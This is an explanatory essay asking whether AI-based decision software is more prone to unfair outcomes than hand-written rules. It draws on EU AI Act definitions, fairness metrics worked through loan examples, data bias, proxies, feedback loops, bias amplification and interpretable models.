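# Is AI-Based Software More Prone to Unfair Outcomes than Conventional Software?

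## The claim and what it compares

Banks, employers, insurers and public agencies use software to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a job interview, an insurance policy or a benefit. People call such software unfair when it treats some applicants worse because of their race, sex, age or a similar characteristic, or when it makes more mistakes about one group than another. Computer scientists and lawyers worked on the problem well before the present wave of artificial intelligence (AI), but in the past decade or so much of the research has concerned machine learning, a family of methods in which a computer derives a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote.

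Alongside that research, a belief has grown that software with machine learning is more prone to unfair outcomes than software without it. Rezaei Nasab, Dashti and colleagues (2024) make a cautious version of this claim about mobile apps in *Fairness Concerns in App Reviews*. They write that any app can behave unfairly, but "posit" that the chance may be higher in apps that use AI. One reason is that an AI model can absorb bias from its training data, the past examples from which it learns its rule, and then keep applying that bias. The other is that the algorithm may be opaque, meaning that people cannot tell how it reaches its decisions, and bias can persist there too.

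Rezaei Nasab and colleagues assume that AI-based software is more prone to unfair outcomes than conventional software, and they give this as a reason for studying AI-based apps. They collected user reviews from 108 of these apps and from no other kind, so their results can't show whether the assumption is true.

European lawmakers have been less cautious. Their 2026 regulation amending the EU's AI Act (available on EUR-Lex) lists bias and a lack of transparency among the "specific risks inherent to AI systems". Researchers have often used definitions that rule out the comparison. *Software Fairness* (Soremekun, Papadakis and colleagues, 2022) surveys 164 publications, all on software that learns from data, and defines software fairness as a property of "learning-based systems". That definition excludes, for example, a hand-written program that rejects every applicant over 60.

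### One loan decision, built two ways

A bank that wants to automate its decisions on small personal loans could ask its credit staff to write down the conditions for approval. They might approve anyone who earns at least €2,000 a month, owes less than 40% of a year's income and has missed no payment in the past twelve months, and refuse everyone else. A programmer would then turn these conditions into code. Anyone who has the list can work out the decision for any applicant by hand, and if a condition is unfair, a person wrote it, whether or not they realized it was unfair.

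Or the bank could collect the records of 50,000 past loans. Each record has a label, the recorded answer the model learns to predict, which here is "repaid" or "defaulted". A training program then searches for the rule that best predicts the label from the other columns, such as income, debts, occupation and perhaps postcode. The resulting model gives each new applicant a probability of default, and the bank refuses anyone above, say, 20%. People at the bank still decide which loans to include, which columns to keep, what to predict and where to put the cut-off, but they don't decide how much a missed payment should count.

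In conventional software, people write the decision rules as explicit conditions, formulas or point scores. AI-based software contains at least one decision rule that a machine-learning method learned from data. It nearly always contains written rules too, such as the 20% cut-off.

Many real lenders sit somewhere between the two. Credit scores rest mostly on logistic regression, decision trees and similar statistical techniques, according to the EBF's *Joint Industry Statement on AI Definition* (2024), in which European financial firms argued for keeping credit scoring clear of disruption from the new law. Logistic regression adds up an applicant's characteristics, each multiplied by a weight, and converts the sum into a probability:

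p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁ × (debt ratio) + b₂ × (missed payments) + …

An analyst chooses the characteristics and the form of the equation, as with a written rule, and the computer chooses the weights b₀, b₁ and b₂ that make the probabilities fit the past loans as closely as possible, as with a learned rule. The equation is short enough to read, and every weight has a plain meaning.

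Point scores are also hard to classify as written or learned rules. A bank can multiply the fitted weights by a constant, round them and print a scorecard that gives 40 points for ten years in the same job and subtracts 25 for a missed payment. A credit manager could have written an identical card by hand. The rule is written if managers chose the points from experience, and learned if a computer fitted them to old files. If those files record a former loan officer's decisions as the outcome to predict, rather than whether customers repaid, the card reproduces the officer's habits.

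### Where EU law draws the line

The legal definition would be convenient to use if it drew the same distinction. Under *Article 3* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, an AI system is a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. It may or may not adapt after deployment. The 2026 amendments changed other definitions in that article but not this one. A recital, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act, adds that the definition should not cover systems that only execute rules defined by people.

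The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) count some software with hand-written rules as AI and exclude some methods that learn from data. The Commission includes early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which were hand-coded with doctors' knowledge, because they draw their own conclusions by chaining the encoded rules. Later, the same guidelines mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference. The amended Act also allows for AI built without training a model, since it applies the data-quality rules for such high-risk systems only to the data used to test them. The learning methods that the Commission excludes include any system whose performance "a basic statistical learning rule" could match.

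Logistic regression is hard to classify as AI or conventional software. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system*, reported that Commission departments disagreed over whether the law should cover its use in credit scoring, and that the dispute delayed the guidelines. The published guidelines exclude systems that improve or speed up "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods", on the ground that they do not go beyond basic data processing. The Commission adds that long use can be a sign that a system does not go beyond such processing.

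The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that the exclusion covers regression only as an aid to optimisation. On this reading, a regression that decides who gets a benefit is still an AI system, and how long people have used a method should not matter. German banks and insurers read the same paragraph as a plain exemption. In the German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026), they worry that the EU's AI Office may withdraw it, and they argue that a stand-alone regression has a fixed structure, traceable results and no capacity to adapt by itself. They have compliance costs at stake. Their description of the method is fair, but it does not directly address the definition, since Article 3 makes adaptiveness optional and does not mention opacity.

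In mid-2026 it was still unsettled whether linear and logistic regression count as AI under the EU's definition. The German actuaries' association DAV (2026) found considerable room for interpretation. The European actuaries' body AAE (2026) backed a request from EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, to exclude generalised linear models, which include logistic regression, from the high-risk class when insurers use them under human supervision to price life and health cover. EIOPA followed up in July with its *Letter and technical annex on the exclusion of GLMs and GAMs* (2026). The request would be unnecessary if these models were plainly not AI systems. In June, the law firm DLA Piper wrote in *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) that financial firms still struggle to decide what counts as AI, a step that comes before deciding whether a system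 belongs in the high-risk class, which covers credit scoring. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the definition authoritatively.

The legal label is therefore a poor way to separate AI from conventional software when comparing fairness. An expert system can legally count as AI even though people wrote its rules by hand, and a credit score fitted to data may legally count as conventional software.

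### Measuring unfairness

Suppose the bank's software sorts applicants into two bands. It predicts that 10% of the low-risk band and 50% of the high-risk band will default, and it approves low-risk applicants and refuses high-risk ones. The table gives invented results for two groups of 100 applicants. It includes whether refused applicants would have defaulted, which a real bank never finds out.

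| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk band, approved | 80 | 50 |
| Defaulters in that band | 8 (10%) | 5 (10%) |
| High-risk band, refused | 20 | 50 |
| Defaulters in that band | 10 (50%) | 25 (50%) |
| All defaulters (base rate) | 18% | 30% |
| Good payers refused | 10 of 82 (12%) | 25 of 70 (36%) |
| Defaulters approved | 8 of 18 (44%) | 5 of 30 (17%) |

The selection rate is the share of a group that gets the favourable decision, which is 80% for A and 50% for B. Dividing B's rate by A's gives an impact ratio of 0.625. In US employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 that is also statistically significant counts as adverse impact. Soremekun and colleagues call equal selection rates group fairness. They distinguish this from individual fairness, which requires that two people who are alike in the ways that matter for the decision get outputs that differ by no more than a small, fixed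 amount.

Error rates show how the software's mistakes are distributed between the groups. The software is about three times as likely to refuse a good payer in group B as one in group A, and much more likely to approve a future defaulter in group A than one in group B. On these measures, too, it appears to disadvantage group B.

Calibration means that predicted rates match observed rates within each group, and here the software is perfectly calibrated. A low-risk score means a 10% chance of default regardless of the applicant's group, and a high-risk score means a 50% chance. A bank accused of discrimination would cite those two rows, while a rejected applicant from group B would cite the row on good payers refused, and both would be citing accurate figures.

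Better programming could not settle the disagreement. Call a group's base rate p and the share of it in the high-risk band h. If the scores are calibrated, then p = 0.1(1 − h) + 0.5h, and so h = (p − 0.1) / 0.4. Group A's base rate of 18% therefore puts 20% of its members in the high-risk band, and group B's base rate of 30% puts 50% of its members there. Half the people in that band would have repaid, so the share of good payers refused is 0.5h / (1 − p). This share grows as p rises, because h rises and 1 − p falls. The group with the higher base rate must therefore have a larger share of its good payers refused and, by similar arithmetic, a smaller share of its defaulters approved. Other default rates in the two bands give the same result unless the groups have equal base rates or the software predicts perfectly. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues in 2016 and Alexandra Chouldechova in 2017 proved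 more general versions.

The bank can give up calibration. If it also approves 32 of the 50 high-risk applicants in group B, it refuses 9 of that group's 70 good payers, or 13%, close to the figure for A. Selection rates are also nearly equal, at 82% for B and 80% for A. But about a quarter of the approved borrowers in group B then default, compared with a tenth in group A, and 70% of B's defaulters get a loan. Whether that is fairer is a question about lending and what people owe each other, not a mathematical one.

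Unequal error rates can arise without machine learning. A scorecard that a credit manager wrote in 1975 would have the same error rates as an AI system if it sorted the same people into the same bands. A study can therefore correctly report unequal error rates in an AI system without showing that they are specific to AI.

### Higher risk of what, and compared with what

The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Writers on AI and fairness use the word more loosely, and a claim of "higher risk" can mean at least four things.

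The claim that AI-based software is more prone to unfair outcomes can mean that a larger share of AI-based systems are unfair. To show this, a researcher would need a sample of each kind of system and a common test for both, which is difficult because most owners keep their software private. The claim can also mean that when a disparity (a difference between groups in outcomes or error rates) occurs, it is larger in AI-based systems. Comparing two systems that do the same job on the same people is enough to test this.

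Software can also differ in reach, which depends more on how widely it is deployed than on whether it uses AI. An unfair rule harms more people in a program that handles two million applications than in one branch office, and Rezaei Nasab and colleagues rely partly on this point when they mention the billions of people who use smartphones. But a tax formula or a benefits program with written rules can also cover a whole country. Finally, an unfair AI system may run for longer before anyone notices. This concern is behind the argument from opacity, and it could hold even if AI-based systems were unfair no more often than others.

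Frequency and total harm can rank the two kinds of software differently. For example, suppose 10 in 100 conventional systems and 5 in 100 AI-based systems were unfair, but auditors caught the conventional failures after one year and the AI failures after five. AI-based software would be better by frequency. If all the systems served equally many people, it would be worse by total harm, with 25 system-years of unfair decisions against 10.

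The choice of comparator matters just as much. The claim calls for a comparison with written rules, which tests whether learning from data adds unfairness that an explicit rule would have avoided. Researchers more often compare a complex model with a simple statistical one, typically logistic regression. Both learn from the same data, so the comparison can isolate the effect of flexibility, meaning how complicated a relation a model can fit. It cannot show the effect of learning itself, because any bias in the labels reaches both models. A third comparator is the human judgement that the software replaces, such as a loan officer's or recruiter's. This comparison may matter most to an employer about to buy a system, but a model that is fairer than a biased recruiter may still be less fair than a well-made checklist.

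The checklist is not a neutral baseline either. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum argued this in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), long before machine learning was common in such decisions. They define a biased computer system as one that systematically and unfairly discriminates against certain individuals or groups in favour of others, and they sort the causes into three kinds.

Pre-existing bias comes from society or from the people who commission and write the program. Friedman and Nissenbaum give the example of a loan-advice system that marks applicants down for living in a poor or high-crime neighbourhood. Postcode is a proxy here, a measured feature that stands in for another, such as race, and the program needs no training data to use it. Technical bias comes from the limits of the machine or from the way designers turn a human matter into code. An airline reservation screen can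 show only a few flights, so any ranking rule favours the carriers it puts on the first page. Emergent bias appears only in use, when the users or the world change and the program does not. Friedman and Nissenbaum discuss the program that matched American medical graduates to hospital posts, which worked against married couples as more of them took part.

All three kinds of bias can arise in a program written by hand. Training data gives pre-existing bias another way to enter, while retraining may help reduce emergent bias. Soremekun and colleagues' definition of bias, published 26 years after Friedman and Nissenbaum's, uses nearly the same words but replaces "computer systems" with "a learning-based software system".

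## How bias in training data enters a model and can grow

The argument that AI-based software is more prone to unfairness usually starts with training data. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), an early and widely read version by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, argues that an algorithm is only as good as its data and that the resulting discrimination is almost always unintentional. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015) explained to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, step by step, how this happens. It also said that formal procedures can reduce discrimination by leaving less room for an individual's bias.

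### Labels that record past decisions

A model learns to reproduce the labels in its training data, so it can also reproduce the prejudices of the people who assigned them. Barocas and Selbst give the example of an employer who has consistently rejected applicants with degrees from women's or historically Black colleges. A model trained on those decisions may reject such applicants too, because nothing in the data separates the employer's prejudice from a sound judgement about skill. Similarly, if managers gave disabled employees lower performance ratings than colleagues who worked equally well, a model trained on those ratings treats them as correct.

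Hand-written rules do not use labels, but they can contain the same prejudice, as they did in an admissions program at St George's, a London medical school. Somebody has to write a prejudiced rule down, whereas a trained model can pick up a habit that the employer never put into words and might sincerely deny.

Prejudiced decisions don't always produce a prejudiced model, though. *Bias In, Bias Out?*, by the economists Rambachan and Roth (2019), showed that the result depends on what the model learns to predict. Suppose a loan officer interviews applicants whose files look identical. The interviews aren't recorded, but they reveal three equally common types of applicant, with a 95%, 80% and 50% chance of repaying. Groups A and B have the same mix, so the average chance of repaying is 75% in both. The officer lends to members of group A who have at least a 70% chance of repaying but, out of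 prejudice, requires 90% from group B. The first two types therefore get loans in group A, but only the first type does in group B. The bank then trains a model on the files, which include each applicant's group.

| What the model learns to predict | Prediction for A | Prediction for B |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment, from approved applicants only | 87.5% | 95% |
| The officer's approval, from all applicants | 67% | 33% |
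| Approval followed by repayment, from all applicants | 58% | 32% |

A model that predicts repayment favours group B, because the officer held that group to a stricter standard and only people who were given loans have repayment records. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. Under their assumptions, the harsher the original decision-maker was to a group, the better that group does under such a model. The other two models reproduce the officer's prejudice, the third because it counts everyone the officer refused as a non-payer.

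Bias reversal requires that the decision-maker know something relevant that the records omit, and that the records show the true outcome. The model must also have the applicant's group as an input or be able to infer it from other features; otherwise the effect can go in either direction. Reversal doesn't make the model accurate. In this example, the model overrates both groups, and overrates B by more.

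Rambachan and Roth tested the idea in a simulation with records of police stops in New York City from 2008 to 2013. They took stops in which officers had searched someone and treated some of the searches as if they had never happened, which let them vary the bias against Black pedestrians in the data. As that bias grew, a model that predicted whether a search would find contraband placed fewer Black people in the riskier half, while a model that predicted the search itself placed more.

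### A target that mismeasures what matters

Labels can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. An employer wants good employees, but has to train the model on a number, such as sales, ratings or months before resignation. Barocas and Selbst note that reasonable people will disagree about what "good" means, and that each definition can affect protected groups differently. If the employer chooses months before resignation, and women resign sooner because their managers treat them badly, the model will learn to rate women as poor hires, even though every date in the personnel file may be correct. The best-known real case is a US algorithm that used patients' health-care costs to measure how ill they were.

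Credit models have a similar problem, even though repayment seems an obvious thing to predict. Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022), in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, imagine a pandemic that causes one group to default more often than others. Records from those years would reflect the pandemic's effects as well as the borrowers' own reliability, so a model trained on them would overestimate that group's risk after the pandemic had ended.

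Written rules are just as prone to this error. A formula that gives priority to patients with the highest past bills also wrongly uses spending as a measure of illness, and a checklist that rewards unbroken employment penalises people who took time off to raise children. Machine learning does not prevent the error, because making a model more accurate does not correct a badly chosen target.

### Groups with few or noisy records

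Training usually minimises the average error over all the examples, so a large group counts for more than a small one. Suppose 9,500 of a bank's past loans went to group A and 500 to group B. A change to the model that prevents one error per 100 people in A but causes ten per 100 in B would prevent 95 errors and cause 50, so training would favour it because the total falls. Estimates from small samples are also less precise. A default rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points when estimated from 500 loans, and less than one point when estimated from 9,500.

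The problem is worst when the qualities associated with success differ between the two groups. Barocas and Selbst describe a job in which a few older employees excel but have different credentials from the many younger ones who also do well. The model will probably give less weight to the older employees' qualities, because its training data includes so few of these employees.

Kumar and colleagues cite a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finding that Black and Hispanic people in the US were more likely than white or Asian people to have no credit record, or one with too little information to score. Lending data also leaves out applicants whom a bank turned down, since nobody knows whether they would have repaid. Lenders try to fill this gap by guessing, and the method they use may affect fairness.

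People who write rules by hand also work from limited experience. A lender who requires three years of credit history refuses everyone with less, however reliable they are. Barocas and Selbst similarly note that a university's reputation may be a poor measure of an applicant's skills, and that employers who rely on it disadvantage groups that attend prestigious universities less often. Collecting more detail would help, but it costs money, and employers may decide that the easy measure is good enough. A model that can use such details may find good candidates whom the simple rule misses.

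### Proxies that survive when the protected attribute is removed

Deleting the column for race or sex often fails to remove the bias, because other columns contain the same information. *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* (Barocas, 2019) discusses this problem under the name "redundant encodings". If past loan officers marked down members of group B, and most of group B lives in three postcodes, a model without the group column can reproduce much of the officers' behaviour by marking down applicants from those postcodes.

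Many weak proxies together can predict a person's group as well as one strong proxy. If a yes-or-no feature is "yes" for 60% of group A and 40% of an equally large group B, a model can use it to guess a person's group correctly 60% of the time. If the model has many such features and they are otherwise unrelated, a simple majority vote is right about 85% of the time with 25 features and about 98% with 101.

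Real features overlap, so each new one usually adds less than this calculation suggests. *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?* (Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect in the health records of about 5.2 million US patients. A model that used only information from names and neighbourhoods scored 0.933 at identifying race and ethnicity, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Adding more than 1,000 other features, including diagnoses, insurance and allergies, raised the score only to 0.944. Models that had the other features but no names or neighbourhoods never matched the first model's score.

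This is good evidence that not every large data set reveals race almost perfectly, but it covers only one kind of data. Cheng and colleagues also cite research in which models identified patients' race from X-ray images with high accuracy. Kumar and colleagues cite an analysis of US mortgage data in which the application variables together predicted race better than zip code did.

It is also hard to say when a correlated feature counts as a proxy. Evolv, a company that predicted how soon employees would quit, found that distance from home to work was among the best predictors. It dropped the feature because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, but Barocas and Selbst report that other companies kept using it. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious point at which a feature becomes too closely tied to race to use, or relevant enough to use anyway.

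Kumar and colleagues describe one possible test, used by the US Federal Reserve, for whether a feature stands in for race. If a feature predicts default only because it stands in for race, it should not predict default within a single racial group. The test is easiest to apply to a linear model, where each feature has one weight. For more complex models, researchers do not agree on how to measure each feature's contribution.

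Lenders used proxies long before machine learning. In redlining, they marked out neighbourhoods where people of colour lived and refused to lend there. A written rule usually relies on a few named proxies, which a reader can find and question, but a flexible model can combine dozens of columns of data, none of which looks suspicious alone. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a hiring model trained on biased labels that infers gender from combinations of words in a CV, whereas a simpler model could use only single words.

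### Feedback from decisions into the next training data

A system's decisions can also shape the records it later learns from. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police records begin with 60 offences in the first and 40 in the second. Each day the software sends the only patrol to the district with more recorded offences, and the patrol finds one offence there. After 100 days, the first district has 160 recorded offences and the second still has 40. The first district's share of recorded offences has risen from 60% to 80%, although the true crime rates are equal.

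Ensign and Friedler (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, used a mathematical model to prove why feedback loops occur in predictive policing. In these loops, police keep returning to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate. Crimes that residents report weaken the loop but cannot remove it. Changing how the system uses the crimes that patrols discover can remove the loop and let the system learn the true rates.

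The feedback loop in the two-district example can arise without machine learning. "Send the patrol where the records show most crime" is a written rule, and it creates the loop because its input depends on its own past decisions. A fixed list of streets to patrol would keep its original bias but would not add to it. AI-based systems are more exposed to feedback when their owners retrain them regularly on new records. A similar problem occurs in lending, where a bank that wrongly refuses a group never sees those applicants repay and so has no record of its mistake.

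### How a gap in the data becomes a wider gap in the predictions

A model can do more than copy a difference between groups. In bias amplification, its predictions show a larger difference than the data it learned from. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, measure this with a formula, given here in the version for a person's group influencing the predicted label:

BiasAmp = (1 / N) × Σ [ y × Δ + (1 − y) × (−Δ) ]

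The sum covers every pair of a group and a label, and N is the number of pairs. Δ is the share of the group that the model marks positive minus the share that is positive in the data. The value of y is 1 if P(group and positive) is greater than P(group) × P(positive), which means that positives are more common in the group than they would be if group and label were unrelated. Otherwise y is 0 and the formula reverses the sign of Δ, so that lowering a disadvantaged group's share of positives further also counts as amplification. A result of zero means that, on average, the model neither widens nor narrows the differences in the data, and a negative result means that it narrows them.

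A training set might contain two groups of 100 people each. In group A, 60 people have a positive label, such as "suitable for the job", and in group B, 40 do. The model's only input is the person's group. Marking everyone in A positive produces 40 errors, and marking everyone in A negative produces 60, so a model that minimises errors marks all of A positive. By the same reasoning, it marks all of B negative.

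| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive in the data | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Marked positive, with a cut-off at 50% | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| Average predicted probability, no cut-off | 60% | 40% | 20 points |

For group A, y is 1 and Δ is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. For group B, y is 0 and Δ is 0 − 0.4 = −0.4, which the formula changes to 0.4 by reversing the sign. BiasAmp is the average of the two values, 0.4. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), on the automated scoring of English learners' work, uses a simpler measure that subtracts the gap in the data from the gap in the predictions. The result here is 0.8, twice the BiasAmp, because this measure adds the changes in the two groups instead of averaging them.

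The cut-off causes the amplification by turning every 60% into a yes and every 40% into a no. The model correctly estimates 60% for A and 40% for B, and a bank that used these figures directly, for instance to set interest rates, would keep the gap at 20 points. In an image model that Wang and Russakovsky re-examined, choosing a better cut-off alone reduced amplification, on an older measure, from 0.040 to 0.001.

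When the decision must be yes or no, the software could avoid the cut-off by accepting a random 60% of A and 40% of B, which would bring BiasAmp to zero on average. But it would then make about 96 errors among the 200 people instead of 80, and it would give different answers to people with identical files.

A manager who knew only the two percentages and wanted to make the fewest mistakes would write the same rule, accepting A and refusing B. This kind of amplification comes from making yes-or-no decisions with too little information, whether a person wrote the rule or a computer learned it. More informative inputs reduce it, and a model that predicted every label correctly would have a BiasAmp of zero.

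However, partial information may not help much. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, calculated how often the most accurate possible classifier predicts the more common of two outcomes. If 75% of people have that outcome, and the features separate the two groups by only half a standard deviation, the classifier predicts it for about 99% of people. Any change that brought this figure closer to 75% would make the classifier less accurate.

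The effect gets worse if the predictions become labels for the next model. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) give the example of a data set of photographs of women in health care who could be either doctors or nurses, with twice as many nurses as doctors. The classifier that makes the fewest errors labels every new photograph "nurse". Once people post the labeled photographs online and developers collect them for training, a larger share of the data is labeled "nurse". In the example of groups A and B, if half of the next training data came from people and half from the model with the cut-off, 80% of A and 20% of B would have positive labels, and the gap in the data would have tripled to 60 percentage points.

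Taori and Hashimoto also show when the loop can amplify bias only up to a limit. Suppose that in each round people label m new examples and the model labels k. If training adds at most δ to the bias already in its data, total amplification never exceeds ((m + k) / m) × δ, however many rounds follow. The limit is 2δ with equal numbers of human and model labels, and 10δ with nine model labels for each human one. A model that tagged a random two-thirds of the photographs "nurse" would keep δ close to zero.

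BiasAmp measures a model's bias relative to its training data, so a model that exactly copies prejudiced labels scores zero, meaning no amplification. Wang and Russakovsky illustrate this with COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. It shows almost no amplification but a large racial gap in how often it wrongly labels people high-risk. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports that, by a different measure, a plain logistic regression trained on COMPAS data increased the data's racial disparity by 20.58%.

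### Too much weight on weak evidence

Some amplification is avoidable because it comes from the training method. Many models learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the model's weights in small steps to reduce error. Leino and colleagues found that with too few examples, this method relies too heavily on weak features, which are only slightly predictive of the outcome. The resulting errors can cancel out if the weak features point towards different outcomes, but if most point towards the same one, the model predicts that outcome too often.

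They demonstrated this with artificial data in which two outcomes were equally common. Each outcome had one strong feature pointing to it, but all the weak features pointed to the same outcome. The best possible classifier would have predicted each outcome half the time. Logistic regressions trained on 100, 500 or 1,000 examples overpredicted the outcome that the weak features pointed to. This bias grew with the number of weak features and shrank as the training data increased. Removing the most overweighted weak features reduced the bias without making the models less accurate.

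Leino and colleagues measured how often a model predicts an outcome, not how it treats different groups. But overpredicting an outcome can lead to unfair treatment if the outcome is unfavourable and one group shows more of the weak signs. A lender's records might contain many weak signs of default that are more common among young people, such as a recent move, a new job or a prepaid phone. A model trained on a few hundred loans could then refuse too many young applicants even if the labels were fair. A credit manager can also overrate weak signs, but would rarely put 200 of them on a scorecard.

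### One model for two groups

A feature can mean different things in different groups. Kumar and colleagues borrow an example from car insurance, in which reckless drivers tend to choose red cars because they look flashy, while Asian drivers choose red because it is a lucky colour and are no more reckless than anyone else. A single surcharge for red cars is unfair to these Asian drivers. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines this problem, aggregation bias, as using one model for everyone when some subgroups need a different one. Conventional software has the same problem if a programmer writes the surcharge in as a rule. A flexible model may avoid it if other columns in the data help distinguish the drivers for whom red indicates risk.

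Training one model on two groups can also widen the gap in accuracy between them. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (Bell and Sagun, 2022) gives an example in which a straight line can separate positive from negative cases in one group, but the other group needs a curve. In this example, a model trained only on the second group is already less accurate than one trained only on the first, and training a single model on both makes the difference larger.

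Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, turn this comparison into a ratio:

ADD = ODD / EDD

The expected difficulty disparity (EDD) is the difference between the groups' average errors on new data when each group has its own model. The observed difficulty disparity (ODD) is the same difference when both groups share one model. Sharing a model widens the gap if the ratio of ODD to EDD is above 1 and narrows it if the ratio is below 1.

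ADD is based on errors, and BiasAmp on how often each group gets a positive prediction. A high ADD does not necessarily mean that sharing a model harms anyone. Suppose separate models have error scores of 10 for group A and 12 for group B, and a shared model has scores of 5 and 10. The gap between the groups grows from 2 to 5, so ADD is 5 / 2 = 2.5, although both groups are better off with the shared model.

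Subramonian and colleagues derive ADD mathematically for ridge regression, a linear method with a penalty that keeps the weights small. They add a step that lets them vary the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, to imitate neural networks of different sizes. They assume roughly bell-shaped data with no missing values, and they warn that some mechanisms may differ in real, nonlinear networks.

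Within these limits, amplification depends on the size of the model and the amount of data. It can happen even if the groups are equally large and the data has no misleading correlations. When there are more features than training examples, models with many parameters amplify the gap between groups, and the effect is especially strong when the two numbers are close. Very small models barely change the gap.

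The strength of the penalty, known as regularisation, also affects how much a model amplifies the gap. In calculations with three features for every four examples, a strong penalty kept ADD near 1 for models of every size, and so did stopping the training early. As the penalty weakened or training continued, models with more parameters than examples generally amplified the gap more. The authors suggest that longer training may let large models learn shortcuts that work better for one group than for the other. Models with fewer parameters than examples generally narrowed the gap under the same conditions, so stopping their training early would lose some of that benefit.

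Subramonian and colleagues also found this narrowing with neural networks trained on images of handwritten digits, coloured red or green at random. They treated the colours as groups and deliberately mislabelled 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. Models trained separately on each colour had very different error rates because the green model learned from much worse labels. A single model trained on both colours did about equally well on each, since it could learn the shapes of the digits from the better-labelled red examples and apply them to the green ones.

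## What opaque rules hide and what simple rules cost

The second argument that AI-based software is more prone to unfairness is that its rules are often too opaque for anyone to find and remove the bias a model absorbs from its data. An unfair condition may then go unnoticed for years. An applicant denied a loan because of it doesn't know what to contest, and the bank may suspect a problem without knowing what to fix.

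In conventional software, "refuse anyone over 60" is one line of code that a clerk can notice, a lawyer can quote and a programmer can delete. A trained model could treat older applicants just as badly without containing any such line, by deducting a few points for each of dozens of proxies for age, such as a landline number or a long tenancy.

### Secrecy, skill and complexity

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. Companies and governments keep their systems secret. Most people lack the skill to read code. And some learned models are so complex that even skilled people with full access cannot follow them.

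Secrecy affects conventional software just as much. COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, is one of the best-known cases of alleged algorithmic bias, but according to Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, it is not a machine-learning model. Experts designed it from surveys and professional knowledge, and its documentation suggests that people could follow the formula if the owner published it. Because the formula is a trade secret, outsiders cannot fully check this description.

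Both kinds of software are also opaque to people who lack technical skill. A refused applicant who cannot program learns nothing from the source code of a hand-written scoring program or from a file of model weights.

Only complexity distinguishes some AI-based software from conventional software, and the two overlap even there. A credit-scoring model fitted by logistic regression can be as short as a checklist, while conventional benefits software may be too complex for any one person to understand after officials have added rules to it for thirty years. But a programmer can still trace a single claim through that software and find a reason at each step, such as "income above the limit". Someone who traces a loan application through a large neural network finds thousands of multiplications, none of which means anything alone.

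A readable rule can still be unfair. Rudin mentions the Burgess model, a hand-made point score from 1928 that counted being a "recent immigrant" as a sign that someone would violate parole, and anyone who used the score could see that item.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin objects to using a model that nobody can follow for decisions about bail, parole or medical treatment, and then building a second model to explain the first. She does not object to machine learning in general.

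The second model only approximates the original. If the two agree 90% of the time, the second model is wrong about one case in ten, and the reader cannot tell which. It can also match the original's results for the wrong reasons. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, which are both correlated with race in the data. A second model could reproduce most of its predictions with the rule "predict arrest if the person is Black", although the original never uses race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted its own equation to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. An explanation can also leave out race when the original model does use it. Popoola and Sheppard's survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) concludes that explanations produced after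 the fact cannot certify that a model's reasoning is fair.

Rudin's alternative is a learned model that is short enough to read. One example came from CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the list of if-then rules with the best balance of accuracy and brevity:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
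- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, this list has error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. It looks like something a probation officer might have written, but a computer learned it from data. A defence lawyer could object, without a statistician's help, that the first rule treats a 19-year-old man worse than a woman of the same age with the same record. The list still predicts arrests, not crimes, so its brevity does not correct for uneven policing.

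Long, hidden formulas have practical faults as well. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of questionnaires with 130 entries will contain at least one error, so two people with identical histories may get different scores. A defendant who cannot see the calculation is unlikely to catch the mistake. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, so judges must weigh it separately, but Rudin suspects that many do not know this.

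Rudin argues that complex models often predict little better than simple ones on structured data, meaning tables of meaningful columns such as age and income, once analysts have prepared the data well. This challenges the usual defence of complex models, which is that they are more accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. The team could read the models, which helped them find errors in the data and correct false assumptions, and this improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

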